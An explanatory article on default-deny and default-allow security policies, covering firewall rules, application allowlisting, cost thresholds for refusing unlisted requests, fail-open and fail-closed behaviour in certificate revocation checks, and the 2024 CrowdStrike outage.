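# Default-deny and default-allow policies in computer security

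## What a default rule decides

A default-deny policy refuses every request that no rule permits. A default-allow policy, sometimes called default permit, permits every request that no rule forbids. Anyone who sets up a security control has to choose between them, because computers receive requests that the people writing the rules didn't think of. Traditional antivirus software uses default-allow and lets a file run unless it matches a list of known harmful files. A firewall at the edge of a company network often uses default-deny and lets in only the kinds of traffic the company has listed.

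Default-deny uses an allowlist of what is permitted, and default-allow uses a blocklist of what is forbidden. Older texts call these lists whitelists and blacklists. The Autonomous University of Barcelona (UAB) teaches default-deny as "closed policy" and default-allow as "open policy". American government standards call default-deny "deny all, permit by exception", a phrase that CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces for network traffic. The University of Toronto lists both policies in a single control against unauthorized software, and either one satisfies it.

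### Who is asking

A program is a file of instructions. When someone starts it, the operating system creates a process, which is the running program. Processes make most of the requests that a control has to answer, such as requests to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. Many systems check a process's request against the permissions of the user who started it. A permission covers one form of access, such as reading a file or changing it. If a user starts malware, which is software written to do harm, its requests therefore carry that user's permissions. *Access Control*, by Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, distinguishes users from processes for this reason.

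When a newly installed program on a Windows computer first tries to receive connections and no rule covers it, Windows may ask the user whether to allow it. An administrator, who has the right to change the rules, can allow it. For an ordinary user, Windows creates rules that block the program whichever button the user presses, according to Microsoft's *Windows Firewall rules*.

Rules also need a way to identify what they apply to. A rule could identify a program by its file name, but anyone can give a harmful file an innocent name. A more exact identifier is the file's hash, a short string of fixed length that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Changing one byte changes the hash, and with a sound formula nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash, so a hash identifies a single version of a single program.

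### The policy as a function

A request has three parts: who is asking, what action they want, and what they want to do it to. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), which describes an access-rule language used at Amazon Web Services, calls these the principal, the action and the resource. The language also lets a rule depend on the circumstances of the request, such as the time of day.

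Write *Q* for the set of all requests a control can tell apart. A policy is then a function *f* that assigns to each request *q* in *Q* one of two values, permit or refuse. Rules usually settle only part of this function. Let *M* be the set of requests that at least one rule matches, let *r*(*q*) be the answer the rules give for a request in *M*, and let *d* be the default. Then:

- *f*(*q*) = *r*(*q*) if *q* is in *M*
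- *f*(*q*) = *d* if *q* is not in *M*

Two policies with the same rules and opposite defaults agree everywhere in *M* and disagree everywhere outside it. The region outside can be very large. *Boolean Expressions in Firewall Analysis* (2022) notes that most firewall rules test only five fields in the header of a packet, the unit in which data crosses a network. These fields are the protocol number, the two addresses and the two port numbers. In version 4 of the internet protocol, which is older but still common, they total 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations.

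*Q* distinguishes between requests only where the control can. A basic packet filter does not examine a packet's contents, so whichever default it uses, it treats a customer's order and an attack on the website as the same request if their headers match.

The default also doesn't decide what happens when two rules match the same request and disagree. Many firewalls resolve such conflicts by reading their rules in order, while Google Cloud gives each rule a priority number. In Cedar, order doesn't matter, and a single matching forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the answer is Allow if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, and otherwise it is Deny. The first condition makes Deny the default, since a request that matches no rule fails it, and the second only resolves conflicts.

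### Three rules, five connection attempts

A firewall is a device or program that controls the traffic between networks, or between one computer and its network. Each packet of this traffic carries the addresses of its source and destination computers. With common protocols, it also carries a port number, which generally identifies the service on the destination computer that should handle it.

Suppose a small firm has one server. Its administrator writes three rules, and the firewall applies the first that matches:

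1. Permit connections from any address to port 443, where the firm's website runs.
2. Permit connections from the office network to port 22, which the administrator uses to log in remotely.
3. Refuse connections from any address to port 22.

Some months later a developer installs a database on the server to try it out. The database listens on port 5432 and accepts connections from anywhere. The developer forgets to tell the administrator. Then five connection attempts arrive.

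| Attempt | Rule that matches | Under default-deny | Under default-allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer opens the website | 1 | permit | permit |
| An employee in the office opens the website | 1 | permit | permit |
| The administrator logs in from the office | 2 | permit | permit |
| A stranger tries the remote login | 3 | refuse | refuse |
| A stranger tries port 5432 | none | refuse | permit |

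Nobody outside the firm could tell from the first four attempts which default it had chosen. On the fifth, default-allow lets the stranger reach the database, while default-deny blocks the attempt even though the administrator did not know the database existed.

Letting the stranger in is a false permission, the granting of a harmful request. If the fifth attempt came instead from an accountant working at home, to whom the developer had promised access, default-deny would produce a false denial, the refusal of a legitimate request, and default-allow would correctly let the accountant in. No rule covers the accountant or the stranger, so the firewall treats them alike, and either default gives the wrong result for one of them.

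The default also affects which rules are needed. Under default-deny, Rule 3 is redundant because the default would refuse a stranger's connection to port 22 anyway. An administrator might reasonably delete it. If a successor later switched the firewall to default-allow, remote login would then be open to the whole internet.

Switching a default changes the outcome for exactly the requests that no rule covers, and people may depend on some of those. For example, version 28 of Docker, a tool for running software in isolated packages called containers, began keeping a container's ports private unless the user publishes them or opts out of the new behaviour. Docker acknowledged that the change was not backward compatible for people who had been reaching containers directly from their local network.

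Firewall products have had different defaults. *Platform-Independent Firewall Policy Representation* (2008), a comparison of three firewall programs, found that iptables let the user choose the default, while pf passed unmatched packets, as did ipfilter unless it was compiled with a special option. One product can also have different defaults for different kinds of request, so it may not be accurate to call the whole product default-deny or default-allow. According to Microsoft's *Windows Firewall overview*, Windows Firewall blocks incoming traffic unless the computer requested it or it matches a rule, and allows outgoing traffic unless it matches a rule. Microsoft recommends that most organisations keep allowing outgoing traffic by default because this makes applications simpler to deploy.

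### Every request has to reach the control

A default rule has no effect on a request that bypasses the control enforcing it. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every request pass through the control. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati list it among the properties of a reference monitor, the trusted component that intercepts requests and enforces the policy. The monitor must also resist tampering and should be small enough to verify rigorously.

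Ordinary software breaks the requirement without an attacker. Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, ship with a firewall tool called ufw. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that when a user publishes a container's port, Docker diverts the traffic before it reaches the rules that ufw manages. An administrator can therefore set ufw to deny all incoming connections by default, check that the setting is in force, and still have a container that is reachable from the internet.

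The same thing happens on a larger scale when offices acquire extra internet connections. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, a handbook from the American standards institute NIST, describes organisations that are supposed to have one entrance to their network but have several, because people set up extra ones ad hoc and often against policy. Traffic that the main firewall would block can come in through the extra entrances.

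Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, considers complete mediation sensible but obsolete. His example is email. A packet filter cannot detect a virus in a message, so it passes the message to servers that scan for viruses and spam, and the recipient may then check a digital signature. No single component makes the whole decision. This is a fair description of modern networks, and it is an argument against the idea of one monitor guarding everything. It is a weaker argument against requiring a check on every access. If some messages could reach the mailbox without going through the virus scanner, the scanner's policy would be as ineffective for those messages as ufw's is for Docker's containers.

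### Default, length and care

A policy's default, the length of its list and the care that went into the entries are three separate matters, though people often speak of an allowlist as though it meant a short list of carefully vetted items. A hospital might record the hash of each of the 40,000 programs on its computers and permit them all without examining any. Some may well be malware, but the policy is still default-deny because it refuses any program not on the list. A firm that blocks three internet addresses, each after a thorough investigation, has a default-allow policy because it permits connections from every other address.

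An allowlist's length is an especially poor guide to its strictness, because making entries broader can shorten the list. Administrators have good reasons to do this. Google Cloud advises that one rule covering a range of 16 virtual machines is easier to track than 16 separate rules. Microsoft recommends making incoming rules as specific as possible, but also suggests using consecutive ranges instead of individual addresses and ports where possible, because many separate filters can slow the firewall.

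A broad enough entry undoes the default. Suppose the small firm keeps its default-deny firewall but adds a fourth rule that permits everything from the office network. An infected office laptop can now reach the forgotten database on port 5432, though nobody decided that office laptops should have access to it. The new rule matches every request from the office, including those no one considered, so the office network is back under default-allow. In terms of the function, the rule has moved these unexamined requests into *M* and given them all the value permit.

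Entries like this are common, and some come preconfigured. The default network that Google Cloud sets up for a customer includes a rule named "default-allow-internal", which permits connections from a range of about 8.4 million internal addresses to all 65,536 ports of TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic. Customers can delete or narrow the rule, and in the document that describes it, Google Cloud advises them to block all traffic by default and allow only what is needed.

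An entry can be too broad in its actions as well as its addresses. One of the sample policies that Cutler and colleagues wrote for TinyTodo, an imaginary to-do list application, lets members of the administrators' team perform any action on anything in the application. If the developers later add an action that deletes every user's lists at once, administrators will have permission to use it immediately, without anyone granting it. The developers may want that, but nothing in the policy prompts them to consider it.

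Designers sometimes knowingly restore default-allow inside an allowlist entry. In Multics, a time-sharing system that many people could use at once, each file carried a list of the users who could access it. Saltzer's *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974) shows how one entry could admit every member of a project called Inventory, and a second could exclude one member, Smith. Together, the two entries form a blocklist of one name inside an allowlist. Anyone who joins the project later gets access unless somebody thinks to exclude them. Saltzer conceded in a footnote that the feature broke one of his own design principles, but he kept it to avoid "the clumsy alternative of listing every nonexcluded project member".

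In 1974, Saltzer drew five principles from the work on Multics. The first was "Base the protection mechanisms on permission rather than exclusion," and the second was to check every access to every object. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* expanded the five principles to eight and renamed the first "fail-safe defaults." Smith's textbook calls it "Deny by Default," which is narrower because the 1975 wording also applies to problems of safety and control outside computer access.

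## The argument for permission over exclusion

Saltzer and Schroeder based their case for fail-safe defaults on the mistakes designers make. Later writers added that good software is easier to list than bad software, and that attackers look for whatever a blocklist leaves out. Each of these claims has exceptions, and even where they hold, someone still has to weigh the consequences of refusing a legitimate request against those of permitting a harmful one.

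### Mistakes that people notice

In a large system, designers will give some files and services too little thought, and the default then determines who can use them. Saltzer and Schroeder considered it safer to deny access in those cases, and they wanted designers to justify granting access rather than denying it.

They also argued that people notice a mistaken refusal sooner than a mistaken permission. If an administrator forgets to give a payroll clerk access to the payroll file, the clerk will probably complain the same morning. If the administrator forgets to exclude a contractor who has left, the contractor can still open the file, but no one's work is interrupted. Users rarely test whether they can open things they shouldn't, so the error may go unnoticed through months of normal use.

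This is true of forgotten entries. Entries that are too broad have the opposite effect:

| Mistake | Under default-deny | Under default-allow |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forgets an entry | A legitimate request fails and the user complains | A harmful request succeeds, perhaps unnoticed |
| Someone writes an entry too broadly | A harmful request succeeds, perhaps unnoticed | A legitimate request fails and the user complains |

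*A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence* (Jonas, Herley and colleagues, 2011) mentions a conspicuous blocklist mistake, in which McAfee's antivirus program classified svchost.exe, an important Windows file, as malicious. An over-broad permission is harder to notice. Saltzer warned that a confused user who grants too much access "may not discover his mistake until too late". The argument therefore favours default-deny only if people forget entries more often than they write them too broadly. Forgetting is probably more common, since it takes no effort. But when a user complains about a forgotten entry, an administrator may respond by permitting far more than the user needed, and people are less likely to notice that mistake.

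Some refusals also go unreported. If a website refuses a customer's order, the customer may buy elsewhere. If a nightly backup loses access to a folder, no user is watching, and the owner may not find out until the folder is lost and has to be restored.

### Thirty programs and 75,000 viruses

Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, based the argument on numbers. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005) ranks default-allow first, under the name "default permit". It ranks "enumerating badness" second, which means listing all the bad things one knows about in order to detect or block them.

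Ranum thought that blocking known threats had once made sense. When there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network, an administrator could think about each one and block it. He estimated that the bad began to vastly outweigh the good around 1992. By 2005 a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and some industry analysts were counting 200 to 700 new threats a month. Ranum had about 30 programs on his own computer. It seemed absurd to him to track 75,000 viruses when he could list those 30 programs and let nothing else run.

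He had tried this approach in his work. For an online bank, he put a device in front of the website that compared each request with a complete list of correctly formed addresses. It diverted any that didn't match to a locked-down server that held only images and error pages. In 1994 he wrote a firewall product that had to alert administrators to unusual entries in its logs. His first version looked for known signs of trouble. The second discarded entries he knew were uninteresting and reported the rest, which included errors he would never have thought to look for.

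The bank's list was feasible because the bank had built the site and could find every address on it. Nobody designs the full set of programs on an office computer.

### What the count leaves out

Ranum compared the programs on one expert's machine with all the world's viruses and found fewer programs. When both are counted worldwide, legitimate programs outnumber malicious ones. Bontchev (2007), in *The dark side of whitelisting*, reported figures from Bit9, a company that was trying to list all legitimate software. Microsoft, IBM, SourceForge and Mozilla were together producing about 1.35 million new program files a day, while antivirus firms had to deal with more than 5,000 new malicious programs a month. Bit9 had listed 2.7 billion files and was aiming for 10 billion.

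Malware multiplied in the following decade, but harmless files remained far more numerous. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017) studied program files from 100 million computers and found that 94% of the files were on only one machine. Among these unique files, harmless ones outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1.

A fairer test of Ranum's argument is whether the list for a single machine is short. Jonas and colleagues had data from 20.7 million computers whose owners had run a Microsoft tool to see whether they could upgrade to Windows 7. The average machine had 110 installed programs containing 756 program files. The tool did not record libraries, the files of shared code that programs load as they run, and the researchers thought a full count might be at least twice as high. An allowlist that identifies files by hash would therefore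 need well over a thousand entries for an average machine.

Updates make entries obsolete. Jonas and colleagues installed two versions of Google's Chrome browser that were only ten days apart. Each version had a folder of 64 files, and 63 of the newer version's files had new hashes, although the researchers thought the files almost certainly did the same things as before.

Scripts are even harder to list, because they are instructions that another program reads as data. Bontchev pointed out that people had written viruses as macros (small programs stored inside office documents) and in the scripting languages of chat programs and even a file editor. A list of program files would include the editor but not the scripts it runs.

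These problems grow with the size of the organisation. Jonas and colleagues found that even after six million computers had reported, each additional one contributed about 1.6 files that no earlier machine had. At that rate, a company with 10,000 computers like those in the study would encounter about 16,000 files missing from a list of every file seen on those millions of machines. The real number would probably be lower, because most of the computers in the study seem to have belonged to consumers, and a company's machines tend to be more alike.

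Poynter (2007), then chief security officer of Bit9, conceded in *Friendly whitelisting and other innovations* that companies which try to list individual files "will fail almost immediately". He proposed listing sources instead, so that any program the company's software distribution server installs goes on the list automatically. He compared this to checking badges at the door instead of running a background check on every visitor. Listing sources makes the list manageable, but an attacker who gains control of the distribution server can get anything onto it.

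Ranum's argument works better for machines that run few programs and rarely change them. Bontchev thought allowlists were unusable in most companies, but he made an exception for tightly controlled ones where a competent administrator keeps a small list and users are not allowed to install anything new. An analyst in eWeek's *Will the Antivirus Market Be Challenged or Complimented By Whitelisting* thought allowlists might suit cash machines and shop tills, but not the typical office laptop.

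### Who has to know what is normal

Daniel Miessler, responding just after Ranum's essay came out, called listing the good a great idea but "just not possible". He wrote that administrators look after systems other people designed and barely have the power to get patches installed. In *Hacking*, a message to a security mailing list, Cruz (2005) agreed with Ranum about default-deny but doubted that owners could carry it out. He wrote that the owners of most moderately complex systems don't know in detail what resources their software needs or what valid traffic looks like.

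Ranum had anticipated this objection, because executives often told him that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program in use. He replied by asking how they could call themselves chief technology officers if they had no idea what their technology was doing. He didn't expect them to know every program in detail, but he thought that without a rough idea they couldn't plan for growth or disasters.

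This is a good answer to an executive who knows nothing about the network, but it doesn't help anyone write the allowlist. A rough idea of what software the network runs is enough to plan how many servers to buy, but an allowlist has to include every library that software needs. If nobody remembers the one library that the payroll program loads at the end of the tax year, the allowlist will block it.

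Dempster (2005), replying to Cruz in the same discussion, took Ranum's point to be that working out what is good takes no more effort than keeping up with malware, and usually less. That may be true of the total effort, but different people do the work. An antivirus company studies each virus once and sells the result to all its customers, for $29.95 a year in Ranum's example. Much of what an organisation needs to know for its allowlist is of no use to anyone else, so it has to do that work itself. According to Tubin (2013), Ranum still argued in a later debate that companies should accept the cost of managing the list.

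### Attackers choose what the list omits

Attackers don't choose their requests at random, so a blocklist that covers 99% of harmful requests won't necessarily stop 99% of attacks. They can alter a program until no entry matches it, and automation makes this easy. Bontchev described a server that generated a new variant of the Storm malware for every download, about 54,000 in one week. Ranum regarded this kind of arms race as a clear symptom of default-allow.

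Tubin, strategist at the security company Trusteer, disputed that the defender always loses such a race. He argued that blocklists can work well against large, untargeted attacks if updating the defence costs less than rewriting the malware, but he did not think this applied to an attacker who spends months preparing to break into one company. Cruz described another good use for a blocklist. If developers have found a flaw in a program but need two weeks to deliver the fix to thousands of systems, a rule that blocks the attack's pattern protects those systems in the meantime, provided the attack looks unlike anything in normal traffic.

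Attackers can also get around an allowlist by finding a weakness in something it permits. Bontchev's example was Code Red, which spread between web servers in 2001 by exploiting a flaw in one of their system libraries. It stayed in memory and never became a file on disk, so an allowlist had no new file to block. Default-deny still has the advantage of limiting attackers to a set of programs that the defender can examine and reduce, whereas the set of programs a blocklist omits is unlimited.

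### When to refuse an unlisted request

These considerations affect how likely an unlisted request is to be harmful. The decision to refuse it also depends on the loss each mistake would cause. Let *p* be the chance that an unlisted request is harmful, *D* the loss from a false denial and *H* the loss from a false permission.

- Refusing is a mistake only if the request is legitimate, so it costs (1 − *p*)*D* on average.
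- Permitting is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so it costs *pH* on average.

Refusing is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*. Adding *pD* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *D*) > *D*, and so the rule is to refuse when

*p* > *D* / (*H* + *D*).

Suppose a firm loses $20 of an employee's time when it wrongly blocks a program, and $50,000 when it lets malware run. Blocking an unlisted program costs less on average if the chance that it is malware exceeds 20 / 50,020, or about 1 in 2,500. The firm should therefore block unlisted programs even if 2,000 of every 2,001 are harmless.

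The measurements by Li and colleagues suggest a value for *p*. A file that exists on only one machine is unlikely to be on anyone's list, and about 1 in 81 of those files was malicious, some 30 times the firm's threshold. At that rate, permitting an unlisted file costs $617 on average and refusing it costs just under $20. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it counts files rather than attempts to run them and because unique files are unevenly spread. Many come from Microsoft's .NET system, which compiles programs on the machine where they will run. Some programming tools generate thousands on a single computer, so a software developer's machine may need a different default from a receptionist's.

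Default-allow can be the better policy when wrongly refusing a request costs more than wrongly accepting one. Suppose a discussion forum loses $2 when it rejects a newcomer's legitimate post, because some newcomers give up, and 50 cents when a moderator has to delete spam. The threshold is 2 / 2.50, or 80%, so the forum should accept posts from strangers unless more than four in five are spam. It should still allow only listed moderators to delete other people's posts.

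Default-allow also suits a public website, because most visitors are strangers, a shop loses money on each customer it turns away, and a visitor who only looks at pages can do little harm. Schneier, in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, noted that casinos also admit everyone except the people in their black book, whereas office doors open only to those with a key. He also objected that default-deny can limit freedom, which is hard to value in dollars. If Apple keeps the list of programs that an iPhone may run, its owner has less say in how to use it.

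Once the firm has a list, it can use the threshold to decide what to do with unlisted requests. The threshold isn't enough to choose between an allowlist and a blocklist, because they leave different requests unlisted, so the firm has to compare total costs. Suppose it receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a year, with the same costs as before. Suppose also that no harmful request matches the allowlist and no harmless one matches the blocklist.

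| Policy | Mistakes in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default-allow, with a blocklist that catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests | 10 false permissions | $500,000 |
| Default-deny, with an allowlist that covers 90% of harmless requests | 100,000 false denials | $2,000,000 |
| Default-deny, with an allowlist that covers 99% of harmless requests | 10,000 false denials | $200,000 |

Default-deny is the most expensive policy in the table when its allowlist is mediocre and the cheapest when its allowlist is good. It costs the same as default-allow when the allowlist covers 97.5% of harmless requests. The table leaves out the labour of maintaining each list, which would make default-deny less attractive in a firm whose software changes every week.

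Attackers also respond to the default. If unlisted programs can run, attackers will send more of them, and *p* will rise. If the firm blocks them all, some attackers will switch to other methods, and a growing share of the programs it blocks will be harmless. An administrator reading the logs might then conclude that the policy achieves nothing, even though it stopped those attacks.

### Harm from listed programs

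The $200,000 in the table is correct only if no harmful request matches the allowlist. Suppose ten of the 100 harmful requests are infected documents, which employees open in a word processor that the firm permits. Bontchev described how such a document can exploit a flaw in the word processor to run hidden instructions, which can then do anything the employee is allowed to do. The ten documents cost the firm $500,000, which raises the total for default-deny to $700,000 and makes the blocklist cheaper.

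Malware can also get onto the allowlist. Bontchev doubted that a company examining more than a million new files a day could avoid approving some malicious ones. Szappanos (2007), in *Application whitelisting*, an article in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, explained why it is harder to approve a file than to reject it. An analyst can call a file malicious at the first sign of harmful behaviour, but has to check every procedure in it before calling it clean. In practice, he wrote, a program gets onto an allowlist because someone trusts its source or because antivirus software found nothing wrong with it, so he called allowlisting "inverted blacklisting". Similarly, a writer in SC Magazine who had spent more than seven years making sure that Microsoft released no infected code said that he had done it with a great deal of antivirus software. By then he worked for an antivirus company and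 had an interest in saying so.

Symantec's Kevin Murray, quoted in Dark Reading's *The Real Dirt on Whitelisting*, recommended using both kinds of list together. In the example, a scanner that caught nine of the ten infected documents would reduce the cost of default-deny to $250,000. The scanner would help much less against a malicious program that was allowlisted because the same scanner had found nothing wrong with it.

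## What happens when the control itself fails

A default rule determines how a working control handles a request that no other rule matches. If the control crashes, loses its network connection or times out, the outcome depends instead on whether it fails closed, refusing every request, or fails open, permitting every request. A failure can affect far more requests than the default does, because a control that has stopped working can't apply any of its rules.

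Suppose the firewall at the small firm with the forgotten database crashes. If it fails closed, customers can't open the website, even though Rule 1 permits them to. If it fails open, strangers can try the remote login, even though Rule 3 blocks them. The firm's default policy doesn't affect either result.

Real systems combine the two choices in all four ways:

| | Fails closed | Fails open |
|---|---|---|
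| **Default-deny** | A router that filters packets and forwards none when it goes down | A packet filter that runs as a program on the server it protects, where packets still arrive if the program crashes |
| **Default-allow** | Older versions of Firefox with an optional strict setting, which rejected a website's certificate if the check for revocation got no answer | The usual revocation check in browsers, which accepted the certificate if no answer came |

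A control's position often determines how it fails. *Building Internet Firewalls*, an O'Reilly handbook, contrasts the two packet filters in the table. Traffic has to pass through the router to get in, so a failed router blocks it. The network delivers packets to the server even when the filter there isn't running.

### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" concerns requests that nobody has listed. They wrote that a mechanism based on permission "tends to fail by refusing permission" (page reproduced for students in Levchenko 2017, *CSE 127*), but they meant a mistake in design or implementation and didn't discuss crashes. Later writers have used the term more broadly. For example, arc42's *Fail-safe defaults* also applies it to software that denies access when a permission check fails to complete.

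Safety engineers call a device fail-safe if losing power leaves it in a state that protects people. A brake engages, for example, and an electric door lock generally unlocks so that nobody is trapped inside. The firewall handbook uses the term in two conflicting senses within two paragraphs. It advises that systems should fail safe by denying access to an attacker, then gives the door lock as a familiar example, although a lock without power lets anyone in. For access controls, "fail closed" (deny access) and "fail open" (allow access) are clearer terms. Browser engineers call the same two behaviours "hard-fail" and "soft-fail".

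### Certificate checks that get no answer

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the file with a digital signature, which shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. The site keeps a matching private key. Anyone who steals that key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, which used to take years, so the authority can revoke the certificate early.

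Revoked certificates form a blocklist. For many years browsers consulted it through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser sends the authority a query about one certificate and waits for a signed reply. If no reply came, browsers generally accepted the certificate. Suppose a thief has stolen the private key of a bank's website and runs a fake wireless network in a café:

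1. A customer joins the network and opens the bank's site.
2. The thief intercepts the connection and presents the bank's revoked certificate.
3. The customer's browser sends an OCSP query, which also travels through the thief's network.
4. The thief discards the query.
5. The browser receives no reply and accepts the certificate.

A thief must intercept the customer's traffic to use the stolen key, and a thief who can do that can usually block the revocation query as well. Adam Langley of Google compared the revocation check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012).

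Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) argues that attackers who can intercept traffic near the website but not near the customer would also succeed. They could attach an old reply from before the revocation, since replies stay valid for days, or use their control of the site to obtain new certificates from other authorities. Hard-fail wouldn't stop either method. Langley made an exception for signed programs, where an attacker who only emails a file can't block the check.

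Browser makers knowingly accepted the weakness because hard-fail would have broken ordinary browsing. Many hotel networks require guests to log in on a secure page before they can reach anything else, including the authority's servers. A browser that required a reply from those servers would reject the login page, and the guest could not get online. Hard-fail would also have let an attacker take down many websites by overwhelming one authority's servers. The check was slow even when it worked. In 2012 Langley reported a median time of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

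GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* took the opposite view. GRC's staff had used Firefox's strict setting since it first appeared and had "never encountered a single problem". The servers were therefore reliable enough for one group of users, but attackers had little reason to target them while almost everyone used soft-fail, so this experience doesn't show how reliable they would have been if every browser had depended on them.

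Browser makers eventually moved the blocklist onto the user's computer. Google's Chrome downloads a partial list, and The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets* confirms that the browser doesn't generally make live checks. Mozilla put Chrome's list at about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Firefox began using a much fuller list for all desktop users in version 137, in 2025. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Firefox's list includes every revoked certificate in the public logs of issued certificates, takes about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day and updates every 12 hours.

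A local list still fails open, since a browser that can't fetch an update keeps using the old list. But the thief in the café can no longer hide a revocation by blocking the customer's connection only during the attack. The thief would have to block every update from the moment of revocation until then.

The industry meanwhile moved away from live checks. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* reports that an industry vote in August 2023 made OCSP optional for authorities and published lists mandatory. Let's Encrypt, a very large certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, because each query revealed to the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service had been handling about 340 billion queries a month.

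Even the fullest revocation list evidently misses some certificates. For APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), Geoff Huston obtained a certificate and revoked it within hours. Two days later, Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still accepted it. One new certificate isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and entries in the public logs that Mozilla relies on may take time to reach its list.

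Short-lived certificates avoid the problem by failing closed. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that any Let's Encrypt customer could choose certificates that last 160 hours, an option available since January 2026. If a key is stolen, the owner replaces it and stops renewing the old certificate, which browsers then reject within a week. The thief can't prevent this by blocking messages, because browsers can detect an expired certificate without receiving one. However, sites depend on the authority for frequent renewals, so an outage lasting several days could take them offline. Most customers haven't switched. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gave 90 days as the usual lifetime in July 2026, and industry rules won't cap it at 47 days until March 2029.

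### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number of affected computers at more than 8 million. The company's product, Falcon, watches each computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect new processes as they start and block malware from writing files.

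CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input value. Falcon receives frequent updates containing patterns to look for. A new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the code that fed data to it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every pattern of this type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike didn't catch the error because its tests also used wildcards there, and the program that checked new patterns was written to expect all 21 values.

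One of the patterns in the July update specified something other than a wildcard, so Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value and reached past the end of its data into invalid memory. When an ordinary program does this, Windows closes it. An error in the kernel may already have damaged something that every other program depends on, so Windows stops the whole computer. Falcon loads early at startup to catch malware that does the same, so after each restart it loaded the same update and the computer crashed again.

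Falcon is largely a default-allow control because it lets programs run unless it recognises an attack. If only Falcon had stopped, it would have failed open, and the computers would have kept running without its protection. But because it ran in the kernel, its failure stopped the whole computer. It therefore failed closed, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost the use of machines that no one was attacking. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers online with Falcon was back to about 99% of its usual level.

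CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that prevents Falcon from reading beyond the data it has. It began testing each field with non-wildcard values. It also started sending new patterns to small groups of computers first and gave customers more control over when and where to install them. Gradual release limits the damage from a bad update, but it delays protection for the computers that receive the update last, and CrowdStrike had designed these updates to respond quickly to new attacks.

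Microsoft worked on recovery as well as prevention. In November 2024 it announced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators send repairs to computers that can't start properly, as TechYes' *Microsoft windows resiliency initiative crowdstrike incident* (2024) reported. It also tightened its requirements for how antivirus companies release updates and respond to incidents. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised selected companies a private preview that July of a system that would let their products run outside the kernel, like ordinary applications.

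Moving security products out of the Windows kernel would be a large change. CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could run entirely outside the kernel. In 2026 CIO Dive reported that Microsoft and its partners had said little publicly about their progress, though everyone involved seemed to recognise how hard the task was. The move would also change how the products fail. If an antivirus program crashes outside the kernel, the computer keeps running without it. That helps an airline that receives a faulty update, but it also leaves the airline's computers without that protection if an attacker finds a way to crash the program.

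### Attackers who cause failures

Failing closed protects secrecy and integrity, because nobody can read or change anything through a control that refuses every request. Failing open protects availability, because legitimate users can keep working. For accidental failures, the threshold from the previous section can help in choosing between them, but the chance *p* that a request is harmful has a different value.

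For the firm in that section, refusing requests made sense if more than about 1 in 2,500 of them were harmful. With an allowlist that covered 99% of harmless requests, about 1 in 101 unlisted requests was harmful, so the firm was right to refuse them. A control that has crashed can't be used to separate listed requests from unlisted ones, so the firm has to allow or refuse them all. It receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a year, so only about 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which is below the threshold. On these figures, the firm should use default-deny while the control works and fail open, allowing all requests, when it crashes.

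If requests arrive evenly through the year, a one-hour failure affects about 114 harmless requests. Refusing them, at $20 each, costs about $2,280, while permitting everything for that hour costs about $570 on average.

This calculation assumes that failures and attacks coincide only by chance. An attacker who can crash the control will send malware while it is down, and a single success costs the firm $50,000 if the control fails open. Failing closed prevents that loss, but an attacker who can keep the control down for 22 hours costs the firm as much in refused requests. Browser makers faced the same problem with OCSP, where soft-fail helped the thief in the café and hard-fail would have helped anyone who could overwhelm an authority's servers.

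### When refusal puts people in danger

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to information. If a computer refuses to show someone a file, that person still has the information they already had. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that this reasoning may not hold for software that controls physical objects. Refusing a command can leave a dangerous machine running, or leave a necessary one switched off.

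One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. In 2016 attackers flooded its internet connection with traffic, and the controllers could no longer reach a remote server. They restarted to try to restore the connection. Because the flood continued, they kept restarting, and their restarts stopped the heating. Someone had to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall. Massacci points out that the result could have been worse if the software had also blocked manual access.

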